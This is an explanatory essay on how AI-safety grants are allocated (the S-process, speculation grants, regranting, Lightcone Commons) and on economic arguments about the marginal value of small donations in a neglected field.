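In an invented example, Ruth and Omar have $300,000 to divide between a theory group, a policy group and a training programme. The funder trusts them equally, so each directs $150,000. For simplicity, the program assigns $50,000 at a time. The table shows how much good Ruth and Omar expect from each successive $50,000, whoever directs it.

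| Evaluator and applicant | First $50,000 | Second $50,000 | Third $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth: theory group | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Ruth: policy group | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Ruth: training programme | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Omar: theory group | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Omar: policy group | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Omar: training programme | 8 | 6 | 4 |

Ruth goes first and funds the theory group, which she scores at 10. Omar funds the policy group, which he scores at 9. Ruth then funds the theory group again, because she scores its second $50,000 at 8 and the training programme at 7. Omar now scores the training programme highest, at 8, and funds it. On their last turns, Ruth funds the theory group a third time and Omar funds the policy group a second time. The theory group ends up with $150,000, the policy group with $100,000 and the training programme with $50,000.

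Averaging the two sets of scores would have given each applicant $100,000. The S-process instead gives the most to the theory group, which Omar considers nearly worthless, because Ruth is so enthusiastic about it. The fund intends this result because it wants to support projects that excite at least one evaluator, even if the others are unenthusiastic.

### The 2025 round

In 2025 the fund recommended $34.33 million for 89 organizations, more than the $10 million to $20 million it had expected to give. About 86% went to AI, according to a rough classification based on the recipients' websites, and about half of the rest went to reducing biological risks. Tallinn will pay about $9.7 million of the total only if the recipients raise money elsewhere.

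The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows how unequal the twelve evaluators' influence was. Six sat on the main panel, three on a freedom panel, whose concerns included preventing AI from concentrating power, and three on a fairness panel. The fund had expected the freedom panel to direct $2 million to $4 million, but it directed $13.99 million. That is about $4.7 million per evaluator, compared with $2.5 million on the main panel and $0.6 million on the fairness panel. All three panels could recommend money for any eligible applicant, so the gap probably reflects Tallinn's confidence in particular people more than his interest in freedom.

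Some groups depended almost entirely on one panel. Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, a research organization, received a recommendation of just over $1 million, of which the main panel contributed $12,000. Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, got $667,000 even though at least two evaluators publicly disowned the recommendation. The fund gave consensus some weight by adding a simulated evaluator whose scores were the average of everyone else's. This simulated evaluator accounted for $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total.

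Other donors who trust the panel can use the same scores to find groups that it liked but could not fully fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) simulates adding $5 million or $15 million to the budget. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, would get $220,000 of the extra $5 million, or $1.21 million of the extra $15 million.

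### Strategic scoring and evaluators who think alike

Omar could get more of what he wants by lying. Suppose he rates the training programme zero, although he likes it. He then spends his second turn on the policy group. Ruth funds the training programme herself on her last turn, because she rates it 7 and a third payment to the theory group 6. Omar spends his last turn on the policy group, which ends up with $150,000. The theory group falls to $100,000, and the training programme still gets $50,000.

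Omar has made Ruth pay for something they both wanted, which raises the value of the whole allocation from 27 to 32 by his real scores and lowers it from 40 to 37 by hers.

The main defence against gaming the system is that evaluators talk to each other. Omar would have trouble explaining a zero for a programme he had just praised in a meeting, and the funder could give him less money next time. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has been an evaluator four times, says in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that people can game the system somewhat, but not without being obvious. That is reassuring for a small panel whose members know each other, but less so for a large one, or if Omar shifted his scores by only a point or two instead of entering a zero.

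Evaluators who think alike are a harder problem, because they can overlook good projects without anyone behaving badly. Suppose each of twelve evaluators has a 70% chance of overlooking a good but unusual project. If they judge independently, the chance that all of them overlook it is about 1.4%. If they all think the same way, the chance is still 70%, the same as with one evaluator.

Independence makes it easier for bad projects to get funded, because they too need only one enthusiast. If each of twelve evaluators has a 5% chance of badly overrating a worthless project, there is a 46% chance that at least one will. The S-process reduces the damage by limiting each evaluator's budget, but it has no veto.

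Three of the six evaluators named in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) returned in 2025, namely Mowshowitz, Nell Watson and Irene Solaiman. Two of the main evaluators in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were leaders of MIRI. The fund recommended $1.6 million for MIRI that year, nearly all of it from the freedom panel, as one would expect if Bourgon and Soares recused themselves. But recusal would not change how they judge other groups' research.

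Evaluators can also influence who applies. In *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, Shapira (2026) encouraged his readers to apply to the round he was helping to judge. This probably brought in some people who would not otherwise have heard of the fund, though they already followed one of its evaluators.

Time may be the most serious constraint. Mowshowitz says that the 2026 round had more than 200 applications even after an initial filter, and evaluators were expected to spend 30 hours on the job. Divided evenly, that is about nine minutes per application. In practice they skim most applications and study a few. Mowshowitz consistently spent more than the expected hours, sometimes several times more, and still thought the process was "clearly breaking down". A year earlier, Mowshowitz (2025) warned in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he could not seriously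 investigate every promising applicant and had relied heavily on rules of thumb.

### Fast grants and small grants

A full S-process round takes six to eight months, which is too slow for a group that will run out of money in two. The Survival and Flourishing Fund therefore also offers speculation grants, typically for up to $400,000. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses trusted people, called speculators, who can approve these grants outside the main schedule. The fund says most recipients get the money within a month of approval.

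The fund later subtracts the speculation grant from whatever the evaluators recommend. If they recommend less than the grant, the group keeps the difference. In 2025, seven of the recommended groups kept a total of $590,000 more than the evaluators would have given them. That was about 9% of the money already paid to recommended groups through speculation grants, a fairly low cost for paying groups sooner. The cost is higher if any group received a speculation grant and then no recommendation at all.

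Speculators also largely determine which applications the twelve evaluators consider. An application normally needs a speculation grant to enter the main round, and more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. An evaluator can still consider an application that the speculators passed over, but this is rare.

Regranting means giving money to a person or fund that chooses the final recipients. At Manifund, founded in 2023, a donor provides a budget and an individual regrantor decides how to spend it without asking a committee. The money can reach a project within days. Regranting works best when the regrantor already knows the people involved, for instance when a researcher wants to fund a promising colleague for three months. But this familiarity also makes favouritism more likely, and a good project that no regrantor has heard of is unlikely to get money. Manifund publishes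 its grants, so outsiders can at least see who funded whom.

The Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. It makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000, mostly to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. Historically it has given about $6 million a year in 100 to 200 grants, an average of $30,000 to $60,000 each. Its fund managers all work part-time, and their combined hours add up to roughly one full-time job. At 1,900 hours a year, they have at most 10 to 19 hours for each successful application, because they also spend time on the unsuccessful ones.

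A small grantmaking team is easy to disrupt. The Long-Term Future Fund has not published a report on its grants since early 2024. In April 2026 it said that it was in transition and hiring new leaders, and that applicants could expect delays. A large nonprofit can usually wait a few months for a grant, but someone who has left a job to do research on a $40,000 grant may have to find another job.

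### Lightcone Commons

Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong. In 2023 Lightcone tried a quicker grant programme in which about five evaluators judged the applications and Tallinn was the main funder, according to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*. The programme had about $5 million and attracted around 600 applications. In 2026 Habryka launched a larger and more open successor, Lightcone Commons, which aims to distribute about $20 million every three months.

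Anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year can join. Funders can choose projects themselves, follow one or more evaluators, or bring their own. When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets (Habryka, 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). Suppose one funder has $10 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while another has $5 million and would give it up to $150,000. The larger funder pays $66,667 of the first $100,000 and the smaller one pays $33,333. The smaller funder then pays the last $50,000 alone.

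This spares funders from negotiating over every grant, but they can still hide their interest in a project. The larger funder could claim to have none and save $66,667, because the smaller one would pay the whole $150,000. Lightcone Commons does let funders revise their choices when someone else changes theirs, and a round ends only when they all approve their own final grants.

Habryka has also tried to reduce the evaluators' workload. *Lightcone Commons* tells them to expect 40 to 50 hours of initial work and another 20 to 30 each round, but they can ignore applications outside their expertise. For urgent cases, a funder can give someone a budget to spend without waiting for the next round. If that person gives a project $10,000 and the next round also supports it, the first $10,000 of the round's support refills the budget.

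Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, and the platform charges another 3%. On a $20 million round, the evaluators would get $400,000 and the platform $600,000, before any discounts for large funders. A commission is a good way to attract busy people, but it gives evaluators a reason to favour what funders already like, and they earn nothing for advising a funder to keep the money.

Lightcone Commons is open in design but not fully independent of the existing donors. Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round if others matched it, Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund about $2 million. Mowshowitz, Soares, Yudkowsky and the head of the Long-Term Future Fund agreed to be evaluators. A group that has failed to impress these people elsewhere could easily fail again here.

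### Speed, cost and openness

| Method | Time to a decision or payment | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Six weeks to three months for the applications it accepts | Many of its grants, but not all |
| S-process | Six to eight months | Amounts by panel and most evaluators' names |
| Speculation grants | Usually paid within a month of approval | Amounts for groups that later receive a recommendation |
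| Manifund | Sometimes days | Nearly everything |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Uncertain during its transition | No grant reports since early 2024 |
| Lightcone Commons | About two months after the deadline, then up to a month for payment | Up to the evaluators; participating funders see almost everything |

The S-process takes roughly 400 hours of work per $1 million granted, compared with about 320 for the Long-Term Future Fund. Most of those hours come from the organization that runs the rounds, which has about seven staff. The twelve evaluators in 2025 would have spent only about 10 hours per $1 million, assuming 30 hours each.

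Coefficient is harder to compare because some of its grants are unpublished. Its AI safety work takes the equivalent of about 70 full-time staff, including support staff. Its AI safety grants in 2026 might total $240 million to $400 million, a guess based on its plan to at least double the previous year's giving. That would mean about 330 to 550 staff hours per $1 million granted. The methods differ much more in speed than in cost. At an assumed $100 an hour, 400 hours would cost $40,000, or 4% of the money, close to the 5% that Lightcone Commons charges.

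Publishing the reasons for a grant lets small donors check or copy the decision, and makes favouritism easier to spot. But evaluators also need to be able to say that a founder is unreliable or that a research plan makes no sense, and few people will write that publicly about someone they expect to meet at conferences. Coefficient has a further difficulty because Karnofsky, in his essay, did not expect grantmakers to be able to justify every hits-based decision fully in writing.

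Lightcone Commons has imported recent applications from the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund, so different evaluators can now judge some of the same projects. Comparing their decisions would show how much an applicant's success depends on who reads the application, though not which evaluator was right.

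## Why a small sum might matter more in a small field

At the Singularity Institute's annual conference in 2009, Anna Salamon, a researcher at the institute, presented one of the earliest attempts to calculate what a dollar spent on AI risk would achieve. Her result was roughly 800 lives saved for every $100 of funding. The New Atlantis (2009) reports two of her inputs, a 7% risk from AI and about 7 billion lives affected. Its reporter found the exercise rather silly.

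Salamon told the audience not to trust the calculation too much, since it contained many simplifications and guesses. But she also said she had discussed it with a lot of people and that the bargain seemed robust. If AI improved gradually, for example, the figure might fall tenfold but still be very high. A few years later she withdrew the claim of robustness and said her estimate had come down, though it was still high.

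By Salamon's figures, a 7% risk to 7 billion people amounts to 490 million expected deaths, and at eight lives per dollar, about $61 million would prevent all of them. Open Philanthropy alone had given more than five times that amount to AI safety by the end of 2023, and few people in the field think the danger has gone. So even if Salamon was right about the first few dollars, later ones must have saved far fewer lives each.

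In 2011 someone who had spent an evening on the same problem at a rationality workshop posted a simpler model on LessWrong. It assumes that one researcher, picked at random from everyone working on AI, will have the insight that makes advanced AI possible. Humanity survives if that researcher takes safety seriously, and otherwise does not. Good papers in respected journals would persuade more researchers to take safety seriously, and donors can pay for papers. The model needs three guesses:

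- A, the chance that somebody builds such an AI: 10%.
- R, the share of researchers whom 100 good papers would persuade: 30%.
- C, the cost of one paper: $100,000, about the full cost of a graduate student for a year.

The reduction in risk per dollar is then:

$$\frac{A \times R}{100 \times C} = \frac{0.1 \times 0.3}{100 \times 100{,}000} = \frac{3}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

Three in a billion, multiplied by 7 billion people, is 21 expected lives per dollar. The post gives "a little over two", which is an arithmetic error. The error matters less because each of the guesses could easily be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

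| Assumptions | Expected lives per dollar | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|
| As in the post | 21 | 5 cents |
| A is 1% instead of 10% | 2.1 | 48 cents |
| The papers persuade 3% of researchers instead of 30% | 2.1 | 48 cents |
| A paper costs $1 million instead of $100,000 | 2.1 | 48 cents |
| All three changes | 0.021 | $48 |
| Also, nine in ten of those researchers would have come round anyway | 0.0021 | $476 |
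| Also, a careful researcher prevents disaster only one time in ten | 0.00021 | $4,762 |

GiveWell estimated at around that time that malaria nets saved a life for about $1,600. The post's writer was suspicious of getting such a good result, but thought that only a further thousandfold penalty could undermine it and could not find one. Five tenfold errors in the same direction would lower the post's estimate by a factor of 100,000, and none of the five looks implausible. The errors could also go the other way. If A is 50%, which many people would now consider low, the original answer rises to 105 lives per dollar.

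The formula also divides the effect of all 100 papers by 100, so it gives the value of the average dollar, not the next one. The first few papers in a subject that nobody respects might persuade hardly anyone, or they might win over the most open-minded researchers and leave the stubborn ones for later papers. The model doesn't distinguish between these cases, although they have opposite implications for anyone considering funding the first paper.

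### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

A more general argument for small fields does not depend on any particular story about how AI will arrive. Karnofsky developed the first version around 2013, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns it into an equation. (80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on careers.) It splits the good done by an extra dollar into three factors:

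$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% increase in resources}} \times \frac{\text{\% increase in resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

Importance is how much good solving the problem would do. Tractability is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar would increase the field's resources, so it is higher when the field has less.

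Suppose that solving a problem would save 100 million lives, and that doubling the field's funding would solve 1% of it. If the field has $10 million, another $10 million would save a million lives, or one for every $10. If the field has $1 billion and doubling its funding would still solve 1% of the problem, saving a life would cost $1,000. The problem is equally important and tractable in both cases, so the hundredfold difference comes entirely from neglectedness.

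80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two points mean a factor of ten, and adds up the scores. In 2016 its scores made AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. A thousandfold advantage is only six points, so scoring AI two points too high on each of the three factors would account for nearly all of it.

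A narrowly defined problem will always look more neglected than a broad one, so neglectedness is harder to measure than it seems. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct spending, and tries to correct for other relevant work by lowering the tractability score. Its example is ageing, where hardly anyone works directly on the causes, but most of the progress has probably come from ordinary biomedical research. It is similarly hard to decide whether estimates of AI safety spending should include ordinary research on reliability.

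*Against neglectedness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the equation itself. The middle terms cancel, so it only restates "good done per dollar". It also breaks down when nobody has worked on a problem, because any increase from zero is infinite in percentage terms. These points are correct but not very serious, since people can often guess at the separate factors when they have no idea of the final answer. A better criticism in the essay is that people treat neglectedness as an argument in its own right. For example, they reject climate change as a cause because governments already spend billions on it, without asking how quickly the value of further spending is falling.

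### Logarithmic returns

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a rule of thumb for how quickly the benefit of each extra dollar falls as a field's funding grows. In a field with many different problems, the total benefit should grow roughly with the logarithm of the money spent, so each doubling of spending does about the same amount of good.

A hypothetical field with 30 equally valuable problems shows why a small sum might matter more in a small field. Ten of the problems cost $100,000 each to solve, ten cost $1 million each and ten cost $10 million each. If researchers start with the cheapest, they solve the first ten for $1 million, the next ten for $10 million and the last ten for $100 million. Solving each group does as much good as solving the one before, but costs ten times as much.

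In symbols, if B is the total benefit and S is the total spent, the rule and the value of the marginal dollar are:

$$B = k \ln S + c \qquad\qquad \frac{dB}{dS} = \frac{k}{S}$$

The constant k measures how much good a given percentage increase in the field's spending does, so it combines importance and tractability. Dividing by S accounts for neglectedness.

AI safety groups spent about $9 million in 2017. Suppose their annual spending grows to $1.8 billion, which is two or three times what donors seem likely to give in 2026. If k stays the same, the marginal dollar does 1/200 as much good, so it takes $200,000 to achieve what $1,000 would have achieved in 2017.

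The rule applies only when the difficulty of a field's problems varies by several factors of ten and isn't strongly linked to the value of solving them. Cotton-Barratt also excludes fields where one discovery is far more valuable than all the others, and AI safety might well be such a field.

Older fields provide some evidence for the rule. If spending grows exponentially and returns are logarithmic, progress should be steady. Cotton-Barratt points out that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown at a roughly constant rate while research spending rose exponentially. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher reported the same pattern for first-rate scientific discoveries in 1978. But drug approvals may have stagnated for other reasons, and counts of drugs or discoveries are a poor guide to how valuable each one was.

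An early dollar may be worth no more than a late one, because S in the formula is everything the field has spent so far, not one year's budget. Suppose safety research becomes useful only when someone builds a dangerous system, and the field has spent $5 billion by that day. Taking away a dollar given in 2017 would reduce that total by the same amount as taking away a dollar given the week before, so each is worth k divided by $5 billion. The 2017 dollar paid for easier research, but if nobody had given it, a later donor would have paid for that research instead.

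The 2017 dollar is therefore worth more than the late one only if it does something that later money cannot, such as attracting other people and funding, or producing results that other researchers need years to build on. Medicine is different, because getting a treatment even a year sooner helps patients. The need to do more than arrive early is a serious weakness in the simple argument for small fields, and much of the case for early donations rests on whether they made the field grow.

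### Whether a dollar has lost as much value as the rule implies

A rise in k would offset some of the 200-fold fall. One reason k might rise is that many people now think the danger is more likely. But someone who put the risk at 10% in 2011 can raise that estimate at most tenfold, to certainty. Even then, safety research would have to be 20 times as productive as it was to offset the whole fall.

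That is possible, since the Singularity Institute had no advanced AI systems to experiment on and today's researchers do. *Against neglectedness* argues that a field sometimes needs groundwork to find out which problems are easy or to make them easy, and that returns may rise during this period. New technology can also raise returns. Research tends to turn up new questions too, so the number of good projects may grow with funding. But nobody has measured how much more productive the field has become, and a twentyfold improvement is a lot to assume.

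The value of a dollar might also fall more slowly than the logarithmic rule predicts. *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* describes a family of curves in which the value of the marginal dollar is proportional to:

$$S^{-\eta}$$

A higher η (eta) means that returns diminish faster, and returns are logarithmic when η is 1. Open Philanthropy has said that it tends to assume logarithmic returns by default, but in 2021 it used an η of 0.375 for GiveWell's charities. A lower η suits a field with many projects only slightly worse than the best ones.

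| Assumed returns | η | Fall in the marginal dollar's value from $9 million to $1.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1 | 200 times |
| Square root | 0.5 | 14 times |
| Open Philanthropy's 2021 model of GiveWell's charities | 0.375 | 7 times |
| Every dollar equally useful | 0 | None |

The square-root curve comes from a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that Cotton-Barratt cites. It compared the number of leading contributors in a field with the total number of contributors, and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in new ones. AI safety was a new field in 2017, so 14 may be a better guess than 200, although the study counted leading contributors rather than useful results.

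In a comment on the Pareto essay, Cotton-Barratt discussed the alternatives. He still leaned towards his own rule for research breakthroughs, but thought a flatter curve might describe opportunities to fund research, because there could be plenty of mediocre research to pay for, especially once a donor advertises a willingness to pay. A flat curve may therefore mean that the first donations did little good, rather than that later ones still do a lot.

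Researchers who cannot tell easy problems from hard ones would also produce a slightly flatter curve, because they work on everything at once. Cotton-Barratt tested this with 100 hypothetical problems of increasing difficulty. When total resources doubled from 1,000 units to 2,000, the marginal value fell by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2. With 200 problems covering a wider range, it fell by a factor of 1.9, so not knowing which problems are easy makes little difference by itself in a large field.

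### Thresholds, increasing returns and hopeless problems

All of these curves are based on the assumption that a partial solution is worth having, which may be false for AI. If any mistake in the goals of a very powerful system would be fatal, a 90% solution would save nobody. *Against neglectedness* calls such cases "clustered value problems" and gives safe AI as a possible example.

If a solution costs exactly $1 billion and anything less achieves nothing, a dollar given to a field with $9 million is worthless unless others provide the remaining $991 million. A commenter on *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* gave a similar example, a drug that costs $1 billion to develop. Doubling a $10 million budget pays for another 1% of the drug, while doubling a $100 million budget pays for another 10%. The project with less funding is ten times as neglected but looks one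 tenth as tractable, so the two factors cancel and neglectedness gives no advantage. A donor who looked only at neglectedness would be badly misled.

Usually nobody knows where the threshold is, which partly restores the original argument. Suppose the solution is equally likely to cost $1–10 million, $10–100 million, $100 million to $1 billion, or $1–10 billion. Raising total spending from $10 million to $100 million costs $90 million and has a 25% chance of solving the problem. Raising it from $1 billion to $10 billion has the same 25% chance but costs $9 billion. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) uses a similar model to derive something close to the three-factor equation. This reasoning holds only while the low cost estimates remain plausible. If everyone who understands the problem thinks it will take at least $1 billion, early money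 can help only by attracting the rest.

Returns can also increase, particularly within a single organization. A group that needs $100,000 to hire a researcher and has only $95,000 can't make the hire, so the last $5,000 may achieve more than the first. *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* (Dalton and Cotton-Barratt, 2017) distinguishes this kind of funding gap from a smooth curve. Gaps appeal to small donors because they can sometimes fill one completely, but the donor of the final $5,000 can't fairly claim all the credit for the hire.

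A small field can also contain groups that have no good use for more money, which a donor who looks only at the field's size would miss. Effective altruists use the term "room for more funding" for the money a group could use well on top of what it already expects to receive. In January 2012, Karnofsky reported that the Singularity Institute's representatives had earlier given him the impression that it had no such room. He wrote that they now said it did, but had shown no interest in explaining how they would use the money.

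A field's neglect is a good sign for donors only when other people have a bad reason for staying away, such as not caring enough about future generations. Some fields are small because their problems are too hard. Almost two thirds of the world's ill health results from ageing in some way, and only a few institutes study how to prevent it, but 80,000 Hours points out that many scientists avoid this research because they expect to fail.

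In 2011, AI safety probably suffered from both kinds of neglect. Academics had reputations to protect, and much of the proposed research was closer to mathematics or philosophy than to engineering. Large budgets have rarely produced mathematical insights on demand. Money is more clearly useful for testing systems that already exist, which is one more reason to think the field has become more tractable.

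### Karnofsky's objections

When Karnofsky wrote GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he already took the danger seriously and doubted the Singularity Institute. In the comments, he complained that the usual arguments for reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) would sound equally good whatever the facts were and whoever was asking for money.

When the number of lives at stake is large enough, no ordinary discovery about a project can make it look like a bad use of a few hundred dollars. If the future could contain a billion billion people, a project with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them has an expected benefit of a million lives. If a donor then learns that the staff are incompetent and cuts the estimated chance by a factor of a thousand, the expected benefit is still a thousand lives. The same reasoning would support almost any other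 project that mentions human survival.

Much of this depends on whether to count people who do not yet exist. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation on existential risk* (2014), Yudkowsky said that he considered creating a life less valuable than saving one, but by less than a factor of ten. Karnofsky was willing to accept this for the sake of argument, but called it very questionable and thought that estimates of how many people would live in the future were speculative too.

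Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later ran the FTX Future Fund, replied to the 2010 post by comparing donations to voting. In some swing states, one vote has about a one-in-10-million chance of deciding an American presidential election, but voting can still be sensible because the result affects so many people. Beckstead argued that a one-in-10-million chance of reducing existential risk by one percentage point would likewise be worth paying for. He thought a lifetime of effective donations could plausibly achieve this, which amounts to an expected reduction of one in a billion.

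Beckstead's figure of one in a billion for a lifetime of giving is much lower than the early calculations. In the 2011 model, each dollar gave a reduction of three in a billion. Multiplied by 7 billion people, Beckstead's figure is seven expected lives. A donor who gave $100,000 in total would pay about $14,000 for each, roughly nine times GiveWell's figure for malaria nets. Beckstead wanted to show that the chance was large enough to take seriously, and he wasn't offering a best estimate. But his figure gives small donors a reason to prefer AI safety to malaria nets only if future generations count for a lot or the true effect is considerably larger.

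Karnofsky answered that small probabilities did not bother him in themselves. He would pay to prevent a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the numbers. He used the term "Pascal's Mugging" for a case where he had no sense of the probability except that it seemed very low. He could not confidently put the institute's chance of success above any particular figure, however tiny. He accepted that someone confident of a chance above 0.01% would reach a different conclusion. The two men therefore disagreed less about expected value than about whether anybody could estimate the numbers.

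### Pulling an estimate towards a prior

Karnofsky made a more formal objection in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). Most charities do not do thousands of times more good than a typical one, so a rough calculation that puts a charity that far ahead is more likely to be wrong than right. Karnofsky argued that a donor should therefore adjust the estimate towards their prior, which is what they believed before seeing the evidence, and adjust it more when the evidence is weaker.

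If both the prior and the errors follow a bell curve, the adjusted estimate is:

$$\frac{\sigma_e^2\, m + \sigma_p^2\, x}{\sigma_e^2 + \sigma_p^2}$$

Here m is the good that an average charity does per dollar, and x is the calculated figure for a particular charity. The standard deviation σ_p measures how much charities really vary, and the standard deviation σ_e measures how far off the calculation is likely to be. In the examples below, m and σ_p are both 1 unit of good per dollar.

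| Calculated good per dollar | Likely error | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.001 |

The charity with the smallest claim ranks highest because its evidence is strong. The claim of 1,000 units barely changes the estimate. If errors grow in proportion to the claims, as they do here, a fundraiser gains nothing by claiming more.

The bell curve makes it practically impossible for any charity to be a thousand times better than average, but Karnofsky said that his argument did not depend on it. Applying the same formula to factors of ten leaves more room for exceptional charities.

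Saving 21 lives per dollar is about 34,000 times as good as malaria nets at $1,600 a life, a difference of 4.5 factors of ten. Suppose a typical charity is as good as malaria nets, charities vary by about one factor of ten, and the calculation could easily be off by three factors of ten. The calculation then gets a weight of one tenth, since 1² divided by (1² + 3²) is 0.1. The adjusted median is 0.45 factors of ten above malaria nets, or about three times as good. The average is about 31 times as good because a small chance of an enormous success raises it.

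If a typical charity is instead only a hundredth as good as malaria nets, and everything else stays the same, the middle estimate falls to about one twentieth of the value of malaria nets and the average to about half. The same calculation, trusted to the same degree, can therefore make AI safety either an excellent buy or a poor one, depending on the prior. Nobody has good data on how much charities of this kind achieve.

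Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) criticizes several proposed remedies for inflated estimates, including Karnofsky's. The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the best-looking option to look better than it is. If ten projects are equally good and a donor estimates each with a similar random error, the one with the highest estimate will on average look about one and a half standard errors better than it is. A correct prior would remove this bias, but the donor would already have to know most of the answer to have one.

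GiveWell conceded that people can rarely make the adjustment with an explicit formula, and it used the argument mainly to defend preferring strong evidence to impressive estimates. That preference is reasonable for an adviser whose readers can choose between well-studied health charities, though even there, GiveWell said in *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* that it had found major problems in one of the most prominent sources of estimates. The preference is much less helpful to a donor comparing AI safety groups, because none of them has strong evidence of that kind.

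### How Karnofsky's view changed

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) repeated his objections at greater length and added that the institute's work might increase the danger. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, read a draft. He acknowledged that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or mistaken in ways the institute had never clearly explained. Karnofsky counted this reply in the institute's favour.

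His decision in 2016 to make AI a priority for Open Philanthropy was a smaller reversal than it looks, because he had doubted the available ways of spending money, not the risk. By then there were more groups to fund, and mainstream researchers had started to take an interest. With better evidence and more credible applicants, he could get a higher estimate from the formula and still distrust bold calculations. Even hits-based giving relies on a venture investor's odds, which are closer to one in ten or one in a hundred than one in a billion.

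More recent arguments for spending on AI risk often don't rely on tiny probabilities. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, counts only people alive today. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. Jones also notes that the United States effectively gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

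This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks AI risk matters only if you multiply tiny chances by trillions of future people. It does not answer Karnofsky's other objection, because $100,000 is the value of removing the risk completely, and a donor still needs some reason to believe a particular group can reduce it. Karnofsky eventually found enough reason in the case of MIRI, the institute he had turned down. Open Philanthropy gave it money and also hired Muehlhauser.

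## What a small donor adds when large donors are present

After Open Philanthropy began funding MIRI, anyone thinking of giving MIRI $5,000 had to guess how Open Philanthropy would react. If Open Philanthropy gave $5,000 less the next time, MIRI would be no better off. How much this displacement matters depends mostly on what the large donor does with the money it saves.

### When a foundation will fill any gap

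Suppose a group needs $500,000 for the coming year, and a foundation has decided to pay for whatever the group can't raise elsewhere. If an individual then gives $5,000, the foundation might cut its grant by $5,000, cut it by less (say $3,000), or leave it unchanged.

The value of the gift, in dollars that do as much good as the donor hoped, is:

$$5{,}000 \times \big[(1-d)\,v + d\,w\big]$$

Here d is the share of the gift that the foundation takes back, v is the value of an extra dollar to the group once it has its $500,000, and w is the value of a dollar returned to the foundation. The group has already paid for its most useful work, so suppose v is 0.4.

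| Foundation's response | Group ends up with | Value if the foundation spends the freed money well (w = 0.8) | Value if the freed money mostly sits idle (w = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts its grant by $5,000 | $500,000 | $4,000 | $500 |
| Cuts its grant by $3,000 | $502,000 | $3,200 | $1,100 |
| Changes nothing | $505,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

Displacement is bad for the donor in the last column, but in the column before it, the gift does the most good when the foundation cuts its own grant by the full amount of the gift. The foundation can then put that money to better use than a group that already has enough.

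But the foundation's staff now decide where the $5,000 goes. They might give it to another AI safety group or a malaria charity, or leave it invested for ten years. A donor who trusts Coefficient Giving's judgement has little reason to object, but someone who gave to MIRI because they thought Coefficient had the wrong priorities has in effect given Coefficient $5,000.

Foundations rarely promise to fill whatever funding gap remains. Karnofsky has said that Open Philanthropy was nervous about providing more than half of a group's budget, though it sometimes provided 95%. Sometimes it estimated its share of the money available from like-minded donors, often about two thirds, and paid that share.

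If the foundation always supplied two-thirds of a group's budget, small donations would attract its money rather than displace it. A group that raised $100,000 elsewhere would get $200,000 from the foundation, and a further $5,000 from an individual would bring in another $10,000. Karnofsky thought outside donations had some multiplying effect, but he put it at less than one to one.

A small donor usually can't find out which of these cases applies. GiveWell has pointed out that if small donors know a large one will fill the gap, they have a strong reason not to give, so the large donor has a reason to keep its plans private.

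### Matching offers

A matching offer is supposed to make a large donor give more, not less, when a small donor gives. The Singularity Institute ran two, each worth up to $125,000. Tallinn and Edwin Evans backed the first, in the winter of 2010 to 2011. *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) lists 19 backers for the second and invites readers to "double your impact" by the end of August. It also quotes Thiel, who called supporting the institute "a very leveraged kind of philanthropy".

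Readers could double their impact only if the backers would otherwise have kept the money or put it to worse use, and the institute didn't explain what would happen to any unclaimed matching money. Two of the backers, Zahra and Cartmell, had been large donors since 2007 and may well have given their share regardless, in which case a reader's $100 donation added only $100.

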